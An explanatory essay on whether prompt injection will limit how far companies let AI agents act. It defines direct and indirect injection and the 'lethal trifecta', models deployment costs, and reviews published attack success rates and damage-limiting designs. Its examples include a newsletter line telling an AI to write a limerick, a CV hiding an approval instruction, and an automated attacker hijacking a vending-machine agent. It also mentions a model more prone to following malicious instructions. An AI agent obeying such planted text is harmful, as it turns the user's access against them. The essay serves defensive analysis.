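# Will resistance to prompt injection be the binding constraint on the adoption of autonomous AI agents?

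## What is prompt injection, and when would it be the binding constraint on agents?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of its user's. In a chatbot, the result may be no worse than a silly answer. But an AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, so an attacker who takes over an agent may be able to search the user's mailbox, run code or make payments.

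Developers have known about prompt injection since 2022 and have no complete remedy for it, but organisations are adopting agents anyway. It is unclear whether prompt injection will limit how much organisations let agents do, or whether agents' ordinary mistakes, their cost or the law will limit it sooner. When several limits apply at once, economists call the one that matters most the binding constraint. Prompt injection could be serious, well known and unsolved without being the binding constraint on adoption.

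### Agents and the single stream of text

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, defines an agent as a system that receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, and carries these out by calling tools, other agents or outside software. The agent observes the results and revises its plan until it reaches the goal or a stopping point. The review adds that people check on an agent much less often than it acts. The definition excludes a model that answers one question and stops, as well as one that reasons at length but affects nothing beyond its own text.

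Most of an agent's value comes from being checked infrequently, and so does much of the danger. A person who approved each of an agent's forty steps would catch many hijackings but save very little time.

At each step, the software around the model assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of what the agent has done so far, and whatever the last tool returned, such as a web page or an email. The model receives this text as one sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of words, and predicts the tokens that should follow. If the prediction is a command to a tool, the software runs the command.

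Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field on a website, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models offer no such separation. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside the model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to give priority to some parts of the text, or mark other parts as data. But David C argues that the model itself still doesn't distinguish data from instructions, so prompt injection may never be fixed as fully as SQL injection.

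Chat models read text in which special tags mark each part as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports measurements in which the influence of these tags fades as the model processes the text, so they do not fully separate one source's text from another's.

Better tags alone would not solve the problem, because people often want an agent to act on instructions it finds. Someone who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the steps on the program's web page, and someone who asks it to deal with a colleague's email expects it to do what the colleague requested. Whether a sentence in a document is a legitimate instruction depends on what the user meant, and the agent can't tell that from the sentence alone.

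### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022 the programmer Riley Goodside posted on Twitter an example of asking GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions and print a boast instead, and GPT-3 printed the boast. The next day the developer Simon Willison (2022) described the example in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and named the attack by analogy with SQL injection. Goodside also tried warning the model in advance about trick directions. Willison has since asked how anyone could be confident that such a warning will work every time, given how many ways there are to phrase an attack.

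In direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. The harm is usually small, because attackers who can reach only their own session mostly affect themselves.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user gives the model instructions. The attacker puts text where a model is likely to fetch it, such as a public web page, an email or a shared code library, and waits for another person's request to bring it in. The attacker needs no password and no contact with the victim's system. Greshake and colleagues compared processing fetched text to running a stranger's program. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat, on code-completion tools and on applications that they had built themselves on GPT-4.

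In David C's example, a recruiter's software uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does, so the candidate never has to break into the software.

Willison distinguishes both forms from jailbreaking, in which users get a model to produce something its maker has forbidden. A developer who mistakes prompt injection for a kind of jailbreaking may dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model maker, when it puts the developer's own customers at risk.

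### One email, and what the agent can reach

A hypothetical bookseller, Priya, has an agent that summarises her unread email each morning. Today, one of the twelve messages is a garden centre newsletter that ends with a request for any AI assistant reading it to open its summary with a limerick about tulips.

The agent fetches the twelve messages. Its software combines them with the developer's instructions and Priya's request, then passes all the text to the model. Most of that text supports writing a plain summary, but one line in the newsletter is a request for a limerick. The model may mention the odd request in its summary, skip it, or write the limerick. Because these systems' output varies from run to run, it might write the limerick on Tuesday and not on Wednesday. If it does, a stranger who knew only Priya's address has changed what her software did, though she has lost just ten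 seconds.

If Priya lets the same agent search her whole mailbox and send messages, an attacker could use a line in a newsletter to request something worse than a limerick, such as copies of her contracts with suppliers. The attacker would need no more skill than before, because only the agent's access has changed.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named the combination that makes such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A single email tool can supply all three, since the mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the agent can reply. Loading an image from a web address can also send stolen text to whoever owns the address, as can a link that the user clicks. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found attacks of this kind between April 2023 and mid-2025, and noted that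 vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. Those fixes do not help people who connect tools from different suppliers, because no single vendor controls the combination.

The trifecta describes theft of data, but agents can do other damage. An agent that pays invoices can lose money without access to any secrets if an attacker sends it a convincing false invoice. David C suggests a broader test, imagining the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Each permission given to the agent adds to that potential damage.

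### What it means for a constraint to bind

The idea of a binding constraint comes from advice to poor countries. Reformers used to hand governments long lists of things to fix, and governments could manage only a few. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, proposed that they look for the few obstacles whose removal would do most for growth. In their model an economy has many distortions, such as taxes or missing markets, and the size of distortion *j* is τⱼ. The effect on welfare *u* of a small change in it is

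du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + (knock-on effects through the other distortions)

Here λⱼ is the welfare gained directly by shrinking distortion *j* a little. The most binding constraint has the largest λ, but not necessarily the largest τ. Hausmann and colleagues give the example of a country with very high taxes on foreign borrowing. Removing the taxes could do almost nothing for growth if firms there see little worth investing in, because they would have little use for the loans.

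For agents, τ corresponds to how bad a flaw is, and λ to how much adoption would rise if the flaw were smaller. Prompt injection could be the worst security flaw in an agent and still have a λ near zero. The binding constraint on agents is therefore the limit that would raise adoption most if it alone were loosened. Loosening a limit on agents can have knock-on effects too. A company that feels safer from attackers may give an agent wider access, and the agent's ordinary mistakes will then do more damage.

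*Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) stresses that studying one factor alone cannot show that it is the binding constraint, because a factor binds only if it is scarcer than the factors that complement it. In 2010, workers in Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, had on average 2.2 fewer years of schooling than workers in the country as a whole. Their wages suggest that a lack of skills was not the binding constraint, since they earned 35.8% less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin. If firms had been short of educated workers, one would expect them to have bid wages up. Evidence that agents are easy to hijack is like the schooling figures for Chiapas, in that it establishes a deficiency but does little to show whether that deficiency is what limits adoption.

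"Adoption" also needs splitting. Breadth of adoption is the number of organisations that use agents at all. Depth is how much sensitive data an agent can reach and how much it may do without approval. A company that sets up an agent to answer staff questions about holiday rules adds to breadth. It adds to depth when it lets an agent refund customers unsupervised. Syed and colleagues sort uses into four tiers by the consequences of failure, and these make a rough scale of depth:

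- low: looking up information, or drafting text that a person reviews
- moderate: scheduling and research assistance
- high: deploying code, handling personnel matters or managing financial accounts, where harm is significant but recoverable
- critical: healthcare, infrastructure and legal systems, where harm may be irreversible

Breadth can grow quickly without any increase in depth, and a count of companies "using agents" would not show the difference. Prompt injection should mostly limit depth, because a hijacked agent can do more damage when it has more access. Some changes in depth are public. For example, Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default on several plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. In that mode, the agent proceeds without asking the user to approve every action.

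### A rule for deploying an agent

A simple model shows when injection changes a decision. Let *V* be the yearly net value of an agent to a company before any attacks: the work it saves, minus its running costs and the cost of checking its output and repairing its own mistakes. Let *N* be the number of items from outside that it reads in a year, *h* the share of them that are hostile, *s* the share of hostile items that succeed, and *L* the loss from one success. The company deploys the agent if

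V > N × h × s × L

Suppose a company's agent handles correspondence and reads 50,000 items a year from outside the company. If one in 10,000 is hostile, the agent reads five hostile items a year. If each has a 2% chance of succeeding, the company can expect one compromise a decade. At $500,000 per compromise, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. The agent is worth $200,000 a year, so the company deploys it and accepts the risk.

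If the same agent had access to the customer database and a compromise cost $5 million, the expected loss would rise to $500,000 a year and the company would not deploy it. If a better model or a safeguard (a protection outside the model, such as a filter on incoming content) then cut the attack success rate tenfold, to 0.2%, the expected loss would fall back to $50,000 a year and the company would deploy the agent. Security would have been the binding constraint, because improving it changed the company's decision.

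Turned round, the rule gives a ceiling on depth. At a 2% success rate this company can grant any access whose compromise would cost less than $2 million, since 0.1 × $2 million equals the agent's yearly value. At 0.2% the ceiling is $20 million. (For simplicity this holds the agent's value fixed. In practice wider access usually makes an agent more useful, which raises the ceiling somewhat.)

Now suppose an agent is not good enough at its job. It saves $300,000 of staff time a year, but employees spend $330,000 worth of time checking and correcting its work. Its net value is minus $30,000, so the company would not run it even if nobody ever attacked it.

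| Agent | Net value before attacks | Expected yearly loss from attacks | Deployed? | Yearly gain from a tenfold lower success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, limited access ($500,000 loss) | $200,000 | $50,000 | Yes | $45,000, same decision |
| Reliable, wide access ($5 million loss) | $200,000 | $500,000 | No | $150,000, decision reversed |
| Unreliable, limited access ($500,000 loss) | −$30,000 | $50,000 | No | Nothing |

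Better security leads to more adoption only in the middle row. In the top row, it saves money on an agent that is running anyway. How much prompt injection constrains adoption across the economy therefore depends on how many possible uses resemble the middle row, compared with the number that better reliability, lower cost or clearer law would unlock.

Progress on reliability can make injection the binding constraint even if the attacks don't change. Suppose a new model halves the unreliable agent's checking and repair costs, to $165,000. Its net value with limited access becomes $135,000, so the company will run it that way. But the expected loss of $500,000 still rules out access to the customer database, so injection, which was previously irrelevant to this agent, now limits its use.

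All of these figures are invented, and the rule leaves things out. It uses averages, but a $5 million loss could bankrupt a small firm even if, at a 0.2% success rate, such losses come only once in a hundred years on average. It also ignores how attackers choose targets and retry. The hostile share should rise once agents hold something worth stealing, and if each attempt succeeds independently 2% of the time, a hundred attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. This helps explain why Willison objects to commercial filters that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". Under the rule above, such a filter would cut the success rate from 2% to 0.1%, and the wide-access agent's expected loss from $500,000 to $25,000. But an attacker who tries a hundred times would still have a nearly 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and more if they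 learn from each failure. However, David C points out that failed attempts can give an attacker away if anyone is monitoring them.

Two other gaps matter for a forecast. First, companies count their own losses, but much of the harm from leaked records falls on the people in them, so companies may deploy agents whose total harm outweighs their benefit. Second, hardly any company knows its own *h* or *s*, so companies act on what they believe these values to be. A frightening news story could therefore lead them to restrict agents as much as a real rise in attacks would.

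Some security specialists reject this sort of arithmetic. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wanted to be confident he could secure such software before committing to ship it. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. An organisation with such a standard could refuse an agent whether injection attacks succeeded 2% or 0.2% of the time. Injection would then severely constrain adoption. Gradual improvements in models would help little, so the organisation would need a design that limited the possible loss.

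### Four signs of a binding constraint

Since nobody can observe λ directly, growth economists look for signs that a factor is binding. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) sets out methods for doing this, and Santos and Hani adapt four signs from it. The first is a high shadow price, meaning that people would pay a lot for a little more of the factor. The second is that growth and investment respond when the constraint loosens. The third is that people try to get round the constraint, and the fourth is that the activities that need the factor least do best. An observer of agents could look for a counterpart to each sign.

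The shadow price of security is what an organisation would give up for a lower attack success rate. In the table it is $45,000, $150,000 and nothing. Signs of it include the premium that buyers pay for a model that resists injection better, their spending on safeguards, and the staff time that goes into approving an agent's actions. But observed prices can mislead. Santos and Hani warn that where lenders ration credit, the interest rate no longer reflects how scarce credit is. Similarly, if an insurer refused to cover hijacked agents at any premium, there would be no price to observe, although the shadow price might be very high. Nor does willingness to pay for better security show that security is limiting adoption, since the company in the top row of the table would pay for it and yet would not change its use of agents.

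If prompt injection were the binding constraint, companies would widen agents' permissions soon after injection became harder and narrow them after a publicised attack. But a new model tends to be more capable and reliable as well as more secure, so a burst of deployment after its release is weak evidence that security had been the constraint. Better evidence would come from a new safeguard around an unchanged model. If companies that add it then let the agent send messages unsupervised, while similar companies without it do not, security was probably holding them back.

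Possible workarounds for prompt injection are easy to find, but their purpose is harder to establish. A company might keep its agent off the open web, let it read but not send messages, or require a person to approve each payment. Approval guards against the agent's mistakes as well as attackers, so its popularity is consistent with either explanation. Stronger evidence would come from measures that make sense only as a defence against attackers, such as letting an agent act freely on the company's own files but forbidding it to open documents from outside. Employees' secret use of a banned agent suggests that the ban is limiting adoption, but doesn't show why the employer imposed it.

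The last sign is called camels and hippos. Hahn, in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, quotes Hausmann's illustration that the few animals that thrive in the Sahara include many camels and hardly any hippopotamuses, which suggests that water limits animal life there. If prompt injection is the binding constraint on agents, the common ones should be those that rarely read text from outsiders or could do little harm if hijacked (the camels), such as an agent that searches a company's own manuals. Agents with the full trifecta (the hippos) should be rare. An example is an assistant that reads incoming mail, can access customer records and replies on its own.

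That pattern alone would not show that injection is the constraint, because agents that read little text from outsiders may have other advantages. For example, a coding agent working on a company's private code reads little outside text, but automatic tests also catch many of its errors. A comparison that isolates injection would keep the task the same and vary the agent's exposure to outside text. An agent that matches payments to invoices needs much the same skill whether colleagues or outside suppliers wrote the invoices. If companies let it work unsupervised on the internal invoices but not on the external ones, its ability is unlikely to be the reason, although suppliers' documents may also be messier.

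Hahn reports that the camel example led the economist Dani Rodrik to doubt the value of asking successful firms about their main problems, since the firms that thrive are those best adapted to the constraint. Hahn replies that a camel would still worry about water, and that the obstacles limiting existing firms may differ from those that keep new firms from appearing. Both points apply to surveys of companies that use agents. These companies may have chosen uses in which injection hardly matters, and may then name reliability or cost as their main difficulty. The surveys would also miss projects abandoned at the planning stage because of injection, since those projects have no manager to respond.

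### The forecast as a question with an answer

A forecast about "the binding constraint" is of little use unless people who disagree can later agree on who was right. It needs to specify a date, a population and a level of access, and it needs evidence of what companies do as well as the reasons they give. The question below covers only companies that already run an agent, so it concerns how deeply they adopt agents rather than how many companies adopt them.

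The level of access is the full trifecta with some power to act. A company grants "full access" if a single agent in its regular operations does all of the following:

- reads messages, files or web pages that outsiders wrote
- can open confidential records about customers or employees
- can send data out of the company or move money without a person approving each action

The question is then: *on 31 December 2028, will prompt injection be the main limit on full access among private companies with at least 1,000 employees in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union that already run an agent?*

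The answer is yes if a published survey of at least 500 such companies, with answers collected in the second half of 2028, finds that (1) fewer than half grant full access, (2) at least twice as many grant the same records and powers to an agent that sees only internal content, and (3) the companies that withhold full access name manipulation by hostile content as their main reason more often than any other reason, such as errors, cost or law.

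The answer is no if companies widely grant agents full access, either because attacks have become rare or because the companies have decided to tolerate them. It is also no if companies limit access mainly because their agents still make too many mistakes. If no survey meets these terms, the question has no answer and forecasters should not score it.

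## How often do injection attacks on current agents succeed?

The deployment rule above measures an agent's resistance to injection by *s*, the share of hostile items that succeed. Published values of *s* vary widely, even for a single model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report of safety tests dated September 1, gives two values for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5. In a test that replayed a fixed collection of attacks people had written against other models, a single attack succeeded 0.4% of the time. Attacks succeeded 90.93% of the time in a test that used an automated attacker trained on the same scenarios as those in the test.

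### How a public competition counted successes

Many current figures on attack success come from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks.

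Each scenario began with an agent partway through an ordinary task. The participant controlled one piece of what the agent would read next, such as the body of an email or a code comment, and had to make the agent perform a specified harmful act. In one, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The harmful act always resembled the agent's real work, so the model couldn't detect attacks just by checking whether a request was off-topic.

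In most scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user to count as a success. Software checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model graded whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. If an agent sent off records and then mentioned it to the user, the attack would count as a failure even though the records had been stolen.

Participants in the competition succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of all attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include attempts that were never submitted for judging, because participants could try an attack, watch what the agent did, and submit only the promising ones. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, 12.8% succeeded.

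A third measure is the rate per scenario, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. It rises with the number of attempts allowed and can be many times higher than the rate per attempt. It is often the more useful figure for a company worried about a determined attacker.

Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. "Upper bound" is too strong, because the concealment rule excluded some harmful outcomes and a better attacker has since done far worse damage in a copy of the same competition.

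### Replaying a fixed set of attacks

Holding a competition for every new model would be slow, so Gray Swan also keeps attacks from its competitions and replays them against new models as a benchmark. The version reported in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they had worked on several models. The attacks tried to steal private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment. By September, Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

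The table shows how often an attacker succeeded in one attempt and within 15 attempts. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate, as explained below.

| Model | Version of the benchmark | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15 if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
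| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 within 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September, probably because of the attacks added to the collection. A single "current" attack success rate for a model therefore depends partly on which attacks the collection includes.

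Differences between models tested on the same version are more informative, and they are large. In July, an attacker with 15 tries was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. A tenfold reduction reversed the company's decision in the earlier example, so for such a company the choice of model could matter as much as any other security measure. In September, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

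Anthropic published these comparisons and its models do well in them, which is a reason for some caution. However, some of the conditions put its models at a disadvantage. Claude ran without protections specific to injection, while the other companies' public services may have included some. Anthropic also leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, because participants tailored their attacks to those models, which would make the comparison unfair.

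### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 5 in July, *p* was 0.2%, so the calculated success rate over 15 attempts is 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%. The measured rate was 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even a true *p* of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The measured rate is also lower than the calculated one for every other model in the table.

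The most likely explanation is that vulnerability is concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose that 29 scenarios in 30 were completely safe, and that each attempt in the other one succeeded 6% of the time. The average over all 30 would be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15, which matches Opus 5's results. An attacker with 15 tries would have a 60% chance of succeeding in the vulnerable scenario and no chance in any other. A company that knows only the average can't tell which kind of scenario its agent is in.

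Because successes are concentrated, repeated attempts also help an attacker less than they would if each attempt were independent. The technology news site The Decoder reported older Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5 in which a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. Independent attempts would have given 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The earlier figure of 87% for a hundred attempts at 2% each therefore probably overstates the risk from an attacker working through a fixed list, though the measured 63% is still high.

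People who invent new attacks do not run out of them in the same way. In the public competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were exhausting the weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues also found attack templates that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several developers' models.

An attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic points out. If success depends mostly on the wording of the email and the type of agent, an email that works on one company's agent will tend to work on others of the same type. Two products with the same average attack success rate could then carry very different risks of many customers losing data on the same day.

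### Coding, computer-use and browser agents

Anthropic also tests its models on particular kinds of work. For coding agents it uses Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan that adapts its attacks to models' responses. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts per scenario against the new model. A second test has 14 scenarios and covers agents that operate a computer through its screen. The browser test had 129 scenarios in July, with ten attempts in each, and professional testers wrote the attacks.

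These are the Anthropic results from July, as a share of all attempts, for models that reason at length before acting (a setting Anthropic calls "thinking").

| Type of agent | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, with safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |

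In the first two rows, the safeguards are probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test adds a filter that blocks risky actions. The 31.5% and 3.70% are for the models without safeguards, and Anthropic sells no browser product in that form.

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate without safeguards fell about thirteenfold in coding and computer use and more than eightfold in the browser. Both models faced the same tests, so this is good evidence of progress against these particular attacks.

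The trend is harder to trace further back. VentureBeat reported from the system card for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, that all 200 attempts to attack a coding agent failed. Yet in July, 7.03% of coding attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, a later model. It seems more likely that the attacks had improved than that the newer model was that much weaker. On screen-based agents, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. In July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of the 14 screen-based scenarios, with or without safeguards, which is a large improvement even if the two tests differ somewhat.

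The table shows that with safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on this result.

The attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios. If one scenario in 20 had been vulnerable, a test of this size would almost certainly have found at least one. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of vulnerable scenarios is 2.3%, the share at which the test would still find none one time in 20. If one scenario in 100 were vulnerable, the test would find none about 27% of the time. A large company could easily have agents doing hundreds of different browsing tasks, and a few of those might be open to attack without contradicting the result.

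Even the 2.3% holds only for scenarios and attacks like those in the test. Anthropic's September version had 110 scenarios, and the testers developed its attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, before trying them on the newer ones. No attack got past the safeguards on Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 in that version either. The result shows that these models resist attacks that worked on an older one, but not how they would fare against someone who spent a month attacking the new model with its safeguards on.

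### Attackers that train on the test

Security researchers have long complained that defences look strong until somebody designs an attack for them. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences that had reported attack success rates of zero. Anthropic cites the same paper as a warning against fixed benchmarks.

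In July, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". For the September system card, Gray Swan built a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the September results for models with thinking on, first without safeguards and then with them.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
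| Coding, earlier Shade | 9.26%, then 2.05% | 2.68%, then 0.39% | 0.3%, then 0.09% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87%, then 12.80% | 90.93%, then 18.21% | 19.47%, then 15.76% |
| Computer use | 0.07%, then 0.07% | 0.18%, then 0.18% | 2.25%, then 1.46% |
| Browser | 2.64%, then 0% | 2.09%, then 0% | 0.28%, then 0% |

The stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in more than 90% of attempts. Probes cut that to 18.21%, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Cherny's description may well have been accurate when he wrote it, but the attacker became stronger within weeks.

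Anthropic calls the new test a useful stress test with a "highly permissive threat model", because the attacker trains on the scenarios it then attacks. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and hundreds of failed attempts might expose the attacker. The 90.93% is therefore not a forecast for a typical company, but it does show that the 0.56% in July was due more to the limits of that one attacker than to the model's resistance.

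The last column is odd because Sonnet 5, the smaller and cheaper model, resisted the stronger Shade in coding far better than Opus 5 did when both ran without safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its robustness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model against which attacks succeeded most often in their competition, was among the more capable. So developers can't count on better models alone to solve injection. Resistance seems to depend on how much effort they put into it specifically.

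OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained solely to attack other models, using as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that kind. Training rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defending models for resisting them and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the public competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human participants had succeeded in 13%. The human success rate evidently depended on the participants' effort or skill at least as much as on the model's security.

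OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI reports that the model's normal abilities did not suffer, and that it does not resist attacks simply by refusing more requests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, the same model had a failure rate of 3.1% on a single attempt, about sixty times higher. Part of the difference is that the benchmark uses indirect injections. But GPT-5.6 had also trained against GPT-Red and not against Gray Swan's participants, so the 0.05% rate may understate how often unfamiliar attacks succeed.

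Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. Anthropic also announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). With releases this frequent, a company that chooses a model for its injection results may be running a different one within a few months.

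### When a different model answers

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark but worse against the earlier version of Shade. The cause was its filters, which are meant to stop people from using it for hacking or biological weapons. When a filter flags a request, an older model may answer instead. For requests that look like hacking, that model is Opus 4.8.

Many coding tasks triggered the hacking filter, which diverted requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8. In the test with the earlier version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those cases. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. In the test with the stronger version, the filter diverted about 64% of requests. Some attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded, but none did in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

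That record may make Fable 5.1 look somewhat more resistant than it is, because the filter could have diverted the most dangerous attacks. But another comparison supports the same conclusion. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are versions of one model with different filters. In July, when Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without the filters, 0.45% of coding attacks succeeded. In September, when it tested Fable 5 with them, 9.70% did. Sonnet 5, which never handed a request to another model, scored almost the same in both months, so a change in the attacker is unlikely to explain the difference.

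This matters to customers because they buy the model together with its filters. A filter that protects against one kind of misuse can make the service roughly twenty times easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. The effect also depends on the task. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where a filter diverted 23% of Fable 5.1's requests, the replacement model did about as well as Fable 5.1.

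Testers can also make mistakes. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed. For Opus 5 without thinking, the corrected September system card gave a success rate of 3.57% for attacks on computer use, about nine times the 0.39% in the July card.

### Which rate a company should plan for

The company in the earlier example receives five hostile items and gains $200,000 from its agent each year. It can grant any access whose compromise would cost less than $200,000 ÷ (5 × *s*). At Opus 5's September benchmark rate of 0.4%, that limit is $10 million. At Opus 5's rate against the stronger Shade, the limit is about $220,000 with probes and $44,000 without. These limits are rough because the tests cover different kinds of work, but the choice between them could decide whether the company gives the agent access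 to its customer database.

Anthropic argues against using the higher rates because, it says, real attackers can't practise on the target. That is true of an agent a company has built for itself and kept private, but less true of a popular coding tool or email assistant, since an attacker can buy the same product and practise on it.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. It gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on. GPT-Red then used an attack developed on the copy against the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, though the losses were trivial. It got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

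Attackers are more likely to spend time and money on practice when there is a lot to steal. An agent that looks up holiday rules will mostly face generic attacks written for other targets, and the benchmark rates of 1% or less are a reasonable guide to how often those succeed. Attackers have more reason to study an agent first if it has access to customer records or payments. So as a company widens its agent's access, *s* probably rises along with the possible loss. A company that applies the success rate it measured on a low-stakes agent to a higher-stakes one will tend to grant too much access.

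## Can an agent be built so that a successful injection does little harm?

The expected loss in the deployment rule depends as much on *L*, the damage from one successful attack, as on the success rate *s*. If the software around a model keeps *L* small, a company can tolerate a model that attackers sometimes fool. Injection would then affect how companies design agents more than whether they use them. Developers can limit the damage in several ways, but each makes the agent less useful.

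### A deputy that anyone can confuse

The case for focusing on limiting damage rests on the difference between prompt injection and SQL injection. In December 2025, David C proposed that developers treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem rather than a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using those privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose authority it is acting on. But David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and therefore impossible to fix this way.

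David C therefore advises developers to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule however an attacker words the text. A second piece of advice, from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading text from some party should have no more power than that party. A stranger can send an invoice to Priya, the bookseller, but can't pay it from her account. An agent that pays invoices received by email seems inherently to break this rule, so it is a good test of the available designs.

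### Removing one part of the trifecta

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world

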